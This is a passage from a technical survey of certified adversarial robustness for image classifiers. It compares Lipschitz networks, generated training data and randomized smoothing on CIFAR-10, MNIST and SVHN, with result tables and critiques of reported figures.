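Once a network is confident, widening the margin further reduces cross-entropy loss only slightly. The AOL loss therefore subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by about u. An offset of √2 corresponds to a target certified radius of 1. The table gives results for the smallest AOL network with different offsets, expressed as target radii. A temperature setting also changed in proportion to the offset.

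| Radius sought | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |

The offset changes certified accuracy at 108/255 by more than 40 points with the same architecture. So a single network's figures at three radii reflect the training target as much as the layers.

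Later losses distribute the margin more selectively. EMMA, the loss that LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset for each image and rival class, so that it demands the most against the rivals that are actually close. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network is too limited to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss,

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

multiplies the usual loss by a factor that vanishes as p, the probability of the correct class after the offset, approaches 1. T is the temperature. Images that already have large margins then stop competing for the network's capacity. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. The benefit on CIFAR-10 is less clear. For the larger BRONet, the new loss added 0.4 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 and lost 0.5 points at 108/255.

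### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained without generated data. LOT, another orthogonal layer, computes (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V iteratively.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2022 version) | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT (2022) | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
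| CPL (2022) | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | **49.0** |
| SLL (2023, corrected) | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | **59.2** | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | **85.0** | **73.2** | 58.8 | 43.3 |

From Cayley to the larger LipNeXt, certified accuracy rose by about 12 points at each radius and clean accuracy by more than 10. AOL still leads at 108/255, three points ahead of the smaller LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower. The offset experiment suggests that this lead comes mostly from AOL's training target. When the small AOL network was trained with a target radius of 1/4, its results were close to those of Cayley and SOC at every radius. The table does not show how BRONet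 or LipNeXt would perform at 108/255 if they were trained to trade away as much clean accuracy.

SLL at first seemed to have overtaken AOL, with 51.3% at 108/255. According to an October 2023 erratum, an implementation fault made the published results inaccurate, and the tables in the BRONet and LipNeXt papers list 47.1%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* still lists the old figure, so comparisons copied from its table overstate SLL's performance.

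These certificates also understate the networks' robustness. Before the correction, Araujo and colleagues' largest network had 70.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.8% certified accuracy at 36/255. At 108/255, the figures were 60.2% and 51.3%. The fault makes the exact gaps uncertain, but they are much wider than SortNet's under ℓ∞.

The better results since 2021 come mostly from architecture, loss and data, rather than the type of layer. Lai and colleagues tested seven layer types in the same LiResNet architecture, with the same loss and generated data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for block reflectors. Cayley layers, which are last in the table above, reached 77.7%, even though memory limits allowed only six of them, compared with twelve block reflectors. At 108/255 they were 0.2 points behind block reflectors. The layer type matters more for speed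 and memory, which determine how large a network can practically be.

### What generated data adds

Hu, Leino and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set and used it to produce extra labelled images. They scored each image with a separate classifier and discarded the 20% that matched their labels least well. That classifier had been trained on 940 million photographs before they adapted it to CIFAR-10, so the filtered images carry some information from outside the dataset.

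Later papers reuse the released set of four million images. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, in per cent.

| Network | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 81.0 / 69.8 / 56.3 / 42.9 | 87.0 / 78.1 / 66.1 / 53.1 |
| BRONet | 81.6 / 70.6 / 57.2 / 42.5 | 87.2 / 78.3 / 67.4 / 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | 85.0 / 73.2 / 58.8 / 43.3 | 88.2 / 79.2 / 68.0 / 54.9 |
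| LipNeXt, 512M | – | 92.7 / 81.7 / 68.6 / 55.8 |

For all three networks with both results, the gain increases with the radius, reaching 10 to 12 points at 108/255. That is about as much as better methods gained in five years without extra data, and it raises every network in the table above AOL's 49.0%.

Generated images also make larger networks worthwhile. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. With generated data, doubling the network to 512 million parameters improved clean accuracy and every certified accuracy, though certified accuracy at 108/255 rose by less than a point. The larger network's clean accuracy of 92.7% is about two points below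 that of an undefended network.

The largest LipNeXt is also competitive under ℓ∞ at a small radius. Its 55.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 108/255 is nearly a lower bound on its certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255. SortNet certifies 56.94% at that ℓ∞ radius, but its clean accuracy is 25 points lower than LipNeXt's. AD-CERT is still well ahead at 65.08%, and neither SortNet nor AD-CERT used generated data.

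### How much data would be enough?

In a 2024 study, Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data quantity by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so that every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and the benefit faded.

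They offer a tentative explanation, which assumes that the prediction on a test image depends mainly on its few nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance that the n-th training image joins that group is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over the training set grows logarithmically with the set's size.

The trend can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the gains from generated images already fall well short of it. Adding four million of them to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at five points each would add over 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255. In Prach and Lampert's own runs with up to a million generated images, the gains also diminished when the network stayed the same size. They suggest that the images' lower quality may be part of the reason.

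Researchers disagree somewhat over whether data or capacity is the main limit. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* describes the leading networks of its time as more prone to underfitting, and Lai and colleagues base their loss on the same view. Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly after 3,000 passes without augmentation. One fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images, so capacity was not the limit for 50,000 images, though it may well be for millions. LipNeXt's results fit that reading, since the larger network lost certified accuracy at the larger radii when trained without extra data but gained at every radius when trained with it.

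Convolutional and fully connected networks also performed about equally well in Prach and Lampert's experiments when trained for long enough. This weakens the suggestion that SortNet's poor results at ℓ∞ 2/255 are due to its lack of convolutions, although the evidence comes from a different norm and a different kind of neuron.

Even a very simple classifier would eventually succeed with more data, but no one could collect enough. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways, based on how the distances between images shrink as the dataset grows. A training set would need at least 10³¹ images to include one within a distance of about 1 of a typical test image.

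## What does randomized smoothing certify, and at what cost?

All the certificates so far apply to networks trained for a verifier or built so that their output changes slowly as the input changes. Randomized smoothing works with any network. It takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, and the certificate covers the result of that vote.

Lécuyer and colleagues first turned this idea into a provable defence, PixelDP. They took its guarantee from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide individual records in a database, but the radii they certified were much smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

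### The radius and why it holds

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for every pixel value. Suppose that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and any other class with probability at most q. Then the winner of the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal random number falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. The other classes share at most 1 − p between them, so q = 1 − p is always a safe choice, and the formula becomes

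R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, or about 163/255.

To see why, we can picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image, which a perturbation moves as a whole. Before the move, a share p of the cloud lies in the region that the network classifies as "cat". The certificate must hold whatever the shape of this region, including the shape that loses most of the cloud when it moves. That shape is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move, σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image, because the move makes the points outside it more common relative to those inside. If the cloud moves by r, the region still contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

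The argument uses only p, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Without more information about the network, nobody can prove a larger radius, because the vote of a network with that flat boundary would change just beyond it. Larger certified radii therefore have to come mainly from networks that classify noisy images better.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program draws 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the network predicts that class. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, the program reports the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The second sample has to be fresh because a class that won the first by luck would have an inflated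 count in that sample.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote "cat", the bound on p is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling matters more when the vote is unanimous. Then the true p could be 1 and the true radius infinite, but the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The program cannot certify more than that for any classifier. (The paper's text says that about 100,000 samples are enough for 4σ, but its formula requires about 218,000.)

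Setting q to 1 − p also reduces the radius when the losing votes are split among several classes. If the winner has 60% of the votes and no rival has more than 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.47 at σ = 0.5, and the simplified one gives 0.13.

A larger σ raises the largest certifiable radius, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, but the added noise hides more of the image. Even at σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, which is 55 times the length of a perturbation of 0.25. Clean training images contain no such noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy ones.

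Cohen and colleagues' 110-layer network certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 43% at 0.5, compared with 22% and 2% for PixelDP. They also applied smoothing to the small residual architecture of Wong and colleagues, where it certified more images than the linear-programming method at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the linear-programming method's heavy regularisation.

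### Adversarial training for the vote

Later in 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, improved the base network by training it on attacks. They had to attack the vote, which requires a different loss, because attacking the network alone was not enough.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. An attack on the average loss can raise it from 1.2 to 3.5 by pushing the second probability down to 0.001. But the network already misclassified that copy, and the average probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. Salman and colleagues instead average the probabilities before taking the loss, so the same change raises the loss only from 0.69 to 0.80. An attack on this loss does better by making the network misclassify copies that it still classifies correctly.

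During training they estimated the gradient from one to eight noisy copies of each image, used the same noise at every step of the attack, and trained the network on noisy versions of the attacked image. The certificate still comes from the same sampling program. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61% to 73% at a radius of 0.25 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Pre-training on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) or adding unlabelled images raised it to 80% at 0.25, and doing both raised it to 81%.

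Each figure is the best result at its radius over a grid of settings, so no single network achieves all of them. Choosing the best results by test accuracy also inflates the figures somewhat.

### Removing the noise first

Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, the base classifier can remove noise from the image before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this step. Diffusion models generate pictures by learning to remove Gaussian noise, the same kind of noise that smoothing adds.

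Smoothing noise and diffusion noise differ only in scale. A diffusion model takes as input an image multiplied by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the noising stage. Multiplying a copy with smoothing noise by √α gives this input if σ² = (1 − α)/α. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α is 0.8. The program finds the stage with that α, uses the model to get a best estimate of the clean image, and passes the estimate to an ordinary classifier.

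Generating a picture takes hundreds of small denoising steps, but a single step worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that later steps add fresh noise and made-up details. Using a single step also makes 100,000 votes computationally feasible.

The combination certified 76.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, using a classifier with 97.9% clean accuracy and without further training. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised this to 79.3%, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The classifier had been pre-trained on a large set of other photos, so this result also depends on extra data. Carlini and colleagues list Salman's extra-data result at this radius as 74.9% instead of 81%, probably because they compare methods only at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Salman and colleagues also tried σ = 0.12, which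 suits small radii.

### Training against the denoiser's errors

The diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so some error remains in the denoised image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the estimated noise. They train the classifier on the noise that makes this error most harmful. For each training image, the program draws random noise, denoises the image, and takes a gradient step on the noise to raise the classifier's loss. It then denoises again and trains the classifier on the result.

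They reran Carlini's fine-tuned method with their own 110-layer classifier. The two methods tied at 69.6% at a radius of 0.25, but the new training scored 5.8 points higher at 0.5 and 0.75, and 3.8 points higher at 1.0. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Method | ℓ2 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues (2019) | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
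| The same with extra data | 81 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022), no training | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| The same with fine-tuning | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuned rerun with a 110-layer network (2025) | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. They cover only 500 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points, and use 10,000 samples per image. The rerun also certifies seven points more at radius 1.0 than Carlini's original, even though the original had a much stronger classifier, so the set-ups must differ in other ways. The new training's gain over the rerun is therefore better evidence that it helps than its lead over older papers.

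On MNIST, denoising helps only at large radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues list certified accuracies of 99.0% at a radius of 0.25 and 88.3% at 1.25 for SmoothMix, a 2021 method that trains on mixtures of clean and attacked images. One version of their own method reaches 94.6% and 92.0% at the same radii. The denoiser lowers clean accuracy by several points on digits that a plain network classifies almost perfectly. Even an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.045 on MNIST, less than half the smaller standard ℓ∞ radius.

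In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let each denoising step adapt to the image without losing the certificate, but they tested the method only on ImageNet.

### A hybrid with an unclear guarantee

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, which combines smoothing with a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. HyCAS adds noise to the image and puts random filters and masks inside the network. Its program computes two certificates for each image. One is the usual smoothing radius. The other is a quarter of the margin between the two highest scores, averaged over the internal randomness, on the basis that the network is 2-Lipschitz.

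The paper calls the margin certificate deterministic, but it estimates the averaged scores from random samples, so the certificate also holds only with high probability. A more serious problem is that the program returns the answer with the larger radius, although the two certificates belong to different classifiers. As with the cascades of 2018, neither certificate accounts for the program switching classifiers at a nearby point.

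The 2-Lipschitz bound is also doubtful. The paper states that any stack of 2-Lipschitz blocks is itself 2-Lipschitz, but the constants multiply, so ten such blocks have a bound of 1,024. An appendix corrects for this by shrinking the last layer, which would divide the margins by 512 for ten blocks. The CIFAR-10 network has 110 layers, so it is hard to see how useful margins could remain.

HyCAS does not set a record on CIFAR-10, even if its certificates are valid. Its best certified accuracies are 70.1% at a radius of 0.25, 56.7% at 0.5, 44.3% at 0.75 and 36.8% at 1.0, all lower than those Salman and colleagues reached in 2019 without extra data. Dhar and colleagues leave that method out of their comparison, and some of the baselines they do include look wrong. For adaptive randomized smoothing, they report 16.2% at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.25. But that method uses the standard radius formula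 for a given total amount of noise, so certifying a single image at that radius would take about seven billion samples.

### Smoothing against deterministic methods

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255. Salman and colleagues used this conversion in 2019 to reach 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The best deterministic result in 2026, AD-CERT's 65.08%, is three points lower, and its clean accuracy is seven points lower.

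Extra training data may explain part of this lead. The 68.2% is the best result among all the networks Salman and colleagues trained, including those with extra data, whereas AD-CERT used only CIFAR-10. Without extra data, their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 must lie between the 73% at 0.25 and the 58% at 0.5, so it could be above or below AD-CERT's. Carlini's fine-tuned pipeline also narrowly beats AD-CERT. It has 91.2% clean accuracy and certifies 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at ℓ∞ 2/255.

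Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 through this conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and here smoothing falls behind deterministic methods. The best networks of Salman and colleagues reach certified accuracies of 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 and 30% at 1.5, far below the deterministic record of 41.78%.

Smoothing has a clearer lead under ℓ2. Without extra data, Salman and colleagues reached 58% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while the best 1-Lipschitz network reaches 49.0% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). With extra data, Carlini's pipeline reaches 65.5% and LipNeXt 55.8% at the same respective radii.

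A deterministic certificate covers the deployed classifier itself, whereas a smoothing certificate covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image, which no one can run. The deployed program approximates that vote with a finite sample, and an attacker can exploit the difference without violating the certificate.

The earlier image, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, has a radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.6 is inside that radius, so the same class still wins the ideal vote, but in the worst case its share falls to 53%. With 100 copies, the program needs about 67 votes for one class to answer with an error rate of 0.1%, so it would nearly always abstain. It would need about 2,600 copies for an even chance of answering. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

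### The cost of the samples

A deterministic network classifies an image in one pass, and for Lipschitz networks that pass also gives the certificate. A smoothed classifier needs many passes just to classify an image, and with few samples it also abstains on some ordinary images. In an ImageNet test with an error rate of 0.1%, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

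Certification needs more noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. Carlini's pipeline processes 825 noisy copies per second on a faster card, so certifying one image takes about two minutes, and the test set would take two weeks. The next table shows what can be certified with different numbers of noisy copies, assuming a unanimous vote and a 0.1% chance of error. The times are for Carlini's pipeline.

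| Samples | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 12 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 20 minutes |

A thousand samples are therefore often enough to certify a small radius, and most of the remaining 99,000 serve to certify larger ones. Reducing the chance of error takes far fewer extra samples. With 100,000 samples, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

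Several groups have reduced the number of samples without weakening the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that choose the sample size for each image, use tighter confidence intervals, or reuse an earlier certification after small changes to the network.

Their own method runs the network only once per image. It treats most of the network as linear around the image, which makes the scores approximately Gaussian under noise. It then replaces the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution and draws its samples from that. Each sample is just a short list of random numbers, one per class. Lin and colleagues report that certification takes almost ten times less computation and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, which can't process many noisy copies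 at once.

The confidence bound in this method accounts for random sampling error but not, by itself, for errors in the approximations. Lin and colleagues give a separate theoretical argument that the certificate is valid, which the original procedure doesn't need because it samples the actual network. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but smoothing uses noise far larger than the perturbations it certifies against. Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, which is not necessarily a good sign, because with 100,000 samples the ordinary estimate of p is already close to the true value. A much higher estimate on the same network would therefore be wrong, except where the vote is nearly unanimous.

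### Why the average certified radius misleads

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which Hedayatnia and colleagues define as the mean radius over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The objection is that this gives easy images too much weight, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.55 to 0.60 on a hard image adds 0.06 to its radius, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy one adds 0.38.

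A training method can increase the average radius by sacrificing accuracy on hard images. For example, at σ = 0.5, a classifier that labels 60 of 100 images correctly, each with p = 0.9, has an average radius of 0.38. A classifier that labels only 25 correctly, but each with p = 0.9999, has an average radius of 0.46.

The average radius also rises with the noise level for a classifier that ignores the image. A classifier that always answers "cat" gives the same answer for every noisy sample. With 100,000 samples, its average radius is 0.19 at σ = 0.5 and 0.76 at σ = 2, although it is right about only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 10% at both noise levels, compared with 60% and 25% for the other two classifiers.

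## Why is MNIST nearly saturated while CIFAR-10 is not?

Certified accuracy on MNIST has reached 94% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the record is 41.78% at 8/255, a radius almost ten times smaller. These figures understate the gap between the datasets because each is customarily tested at its own radii. The best MNIST network certifies 98.53% of images at a radius of 0.1, and a proof at that radius also covers 8/255. At 8/255, the two datasets would therefore be at least 56 points apart.

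### Where the accuracy goes

*CTBENCH* reports four accuracies for the same seven-layer architecture, CNN7: clean accuracy after standard training, then clean, attacked and certified accuracy after certified training. The differences between successive accuracies split the lost accuracy into three parts. The table gives the figures, in percentage points, for networks trained with MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted average of attack loss and interval loss.

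| | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 99.50 | 99.50 | 91.27 | 91.27 |
| Clean accuracy given up | 0.32 | 0.76 | 12.45 | 36.99 |
| Further loss to attacks | 0.74 | 4.19 | 11.13 | 18.26 |
| Survives attack but unproved | 0.07 | 0.65 | 3.28 | 0.61 |
| Certified accuracy | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network's certified accuracy is almost 56 points below the accuracy of standard training. The verifier accounts for at most 0.61 points of that loss, so nearly all of it comes from what the network learns. Two thirds of the loss already appears on unperturbed images. At 2/255, images that withstand attack but can't be proved robust make up about an eighth of the loss.

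The training method partly determines how the loss divides between clean accuracy and attacks. *CTBENCH* reports that the same architecture, trained on PGD attacks at 8/255, reached 78.71% accuracy on clean images and 35.93% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 24 points higher than MTL-IBP's, and its attacked accuracy was the same. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% under attack. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for either adversarially trained network within 1,000 seconds per image. At this radius, a network that a verifier can handle therefore has much lower clean accuracy than the PGD-trained network and about six points lower attacked accuracy than EDAC.

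On MNIST, requiring a proof of robustness lowers accuracy very little. At 0.3, EDAC has 95.02% attacked accuracy, only about one point above the best certified accuracy of any method, and PGD training has 93.83%, slightly below that certified result. MNIST is nearly saturated in the sense that known training methods do little better on this architecture even when no proof is required.

The remaining MNIST failures are also mostly the same images across methods. At 0.3, none of the six methods in *CTBENCH* could certify 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods failed independently, the expected number would be zero. MTL-IBP fails on 610 images, about three quarters of which no other method could certify either.

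A tighter verifier can prove a few more images robust. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests one on four MNIST networks with certified training, at a radius of 0.2. The verifier certified two to five more images out of 300 than α,β-CROWN, but its certified accuracy was still below the accuracy under PGD on all four networks.

### SVHN behaves like CIFAR-10

MNIST might be easy simply because telling ten digits apart is easy. SVHN is a good test of this idea, since it has the same ten classes but takes its images from street photographs. In 2018, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* applied one method to all three datasets, with these accuracies in per cent:

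| Dataset and radius | Standard training | Clean, IBP | Attacked, IBP | Certified, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.35 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 94.87 | 85.18 | 67.54 | 62.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.34 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.34 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

The SVHN radius is close to the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. Between standard training and certification, accuracy falls by 32.5 points on SVHN and 33.3 on CIFAR-10. It falls by only 7.4 points on MNIST, at a radius 30 times that of SVHN. SVHN's certified accuracy is higher than CIFAR-10's almost entirely because its accuracy under standard training is higher.

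Two comparisons found similar certified accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 at equal radii. In the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues at ℓ∞ 8/255, interval training certified 28.9% on SVHN and 29.0% on CIFAR-10. *MACER* (2020) introduced a training method for randomized smoothing that directly enlarges the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 was 72%, 56% and 39% on SVHN, and 71%, 59% and 43% on CIFAR-10. SVHN digits are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, but certified accuracy was no longer higher on SVHN at radii of 0.5 and 0.75.

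Few SVHN results followed. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that SVHN had not been studied much and had no clear benchmark. Its smoothed classifier certified 59.8% at the ℓ2 radius that covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01, slightly less than IBP. The competing 2018 result by Dvijotham and colleagues is uncertain. The IBP paper gives their verified error as 37.56%, but the table in *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) gives 41.52% for a network with the same clean and attacked errors. The lower figure may come from another version of that paper. If the table is right, IBP led by almost four points, and its 62.40% still appears to be the best ℓ∞ result at 0.01.

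Later papers use SVHN mainly as an extra check. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) had to train its own SVHN baselines, because Salman and colleagues had none, and certified only 500 images. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) used SVHN to compare how wide different bounds become, without measuring certified accuracy. Two benchmarks leave SVHN out. The one by Li and colleagues tabulates MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *CTBENCH* adds TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes.

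Nobody seems to have published a reason for dropping SVHN. One likely cause is that researchers never agreed on a radius. Papers have used 0.01, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, so a new result usually had no earlier one to be compared with. SVHN also behaves so much like CIFAR-10 that testing on it adds little for the computing time it takes, whereas TinyImageNet tests something new.

### Pixels that are almost black or white

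Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can remove most of the perturbation before it does anything else. Two ReLUs per pixel are enough. For a pixel value x, let

z = ReLU(1 − ReLU((0.7 − x)/0.4)).

If an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, the inner value is at least 1 and z is exactly 0. If the attacker can lower a white pixel to no less than 0.7, the inner value is 0 and z is exactly 1. This step removes the perturbation, so interval arithmetic gives z an interval of zero width in both cases. If every pixel were pure black or white, a network with this first step would be as accurate at radius 0.3 as on clean images, and plain IBP would certify that accuracy.

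Real MNIST digits also have grey pixels along their stroke edges. For a pixel at 0.5, an attacker can move z anywhere between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore change z mostly along the digit's outlines, which fits the small but persistent loss at a radius of 0.3. Even at a radius of 0.4, or 102 grey levels, IBP certified 85% of the test images in 2018.

The limits of the pixel range also help on MNIST. A black pixel can only become brighter and a white one only darker, whereas most pixels in a photograph can change in either direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes searches for adversarial examples in many independent directions around each image. The search found adversarial examples in fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of MNIST test images, and in more than 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. Most of the MNIST adversarial examples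 lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of the permitted pixel range.

Thresholding does not transfer to photographs. If CIFAR-10's pixel values were spread evenly, about 190 of the 3,072 in each image would lie within eight grey levels of any given threshold, and an attacker could flip them all. Reducing each colour to two levels would also remove much of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

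### Distances between classes

Another possible explanation is that CIFAR-10's classes lie too close together. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and no classifier can be robust and correct on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images of different classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). It was 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.094 on SVHN. The SVHN figure excludes three images that were mislabelled duplicates or very noisy. The next table shows these distances divided by 2ε alongside the best deterministic certified accuracy.

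| Dataset and radius | Smallest distance ÷ 2ε | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.7 | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2 | 94.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 4.7 | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 13.5 | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.4 | 41.8% |

Every ratio is above 1, so no two training images from different classes are close enough to rule out a perfect robust classifier. The ratios also don't predict certified accuracy. MNIST at 0.3 has the smallest ratio in the table and one of the highest certified accuracies, while CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has by far the largest ratio but a certified accuracy of only two thirds.

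Yang and colleagues go further and prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Their classifier picks the nearest class, like the ℓ∞-distance network that memorises its training images, but it measures the distance to the set of all images that could belong to the class.

When a classifier has only a training set to compare against, a new image of a cat is some distance from the nearest known cat. The nearest dog may be only slightly farther away, in which case the image's certified radius is close to zero. The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that 50,000 images are enough to find it.

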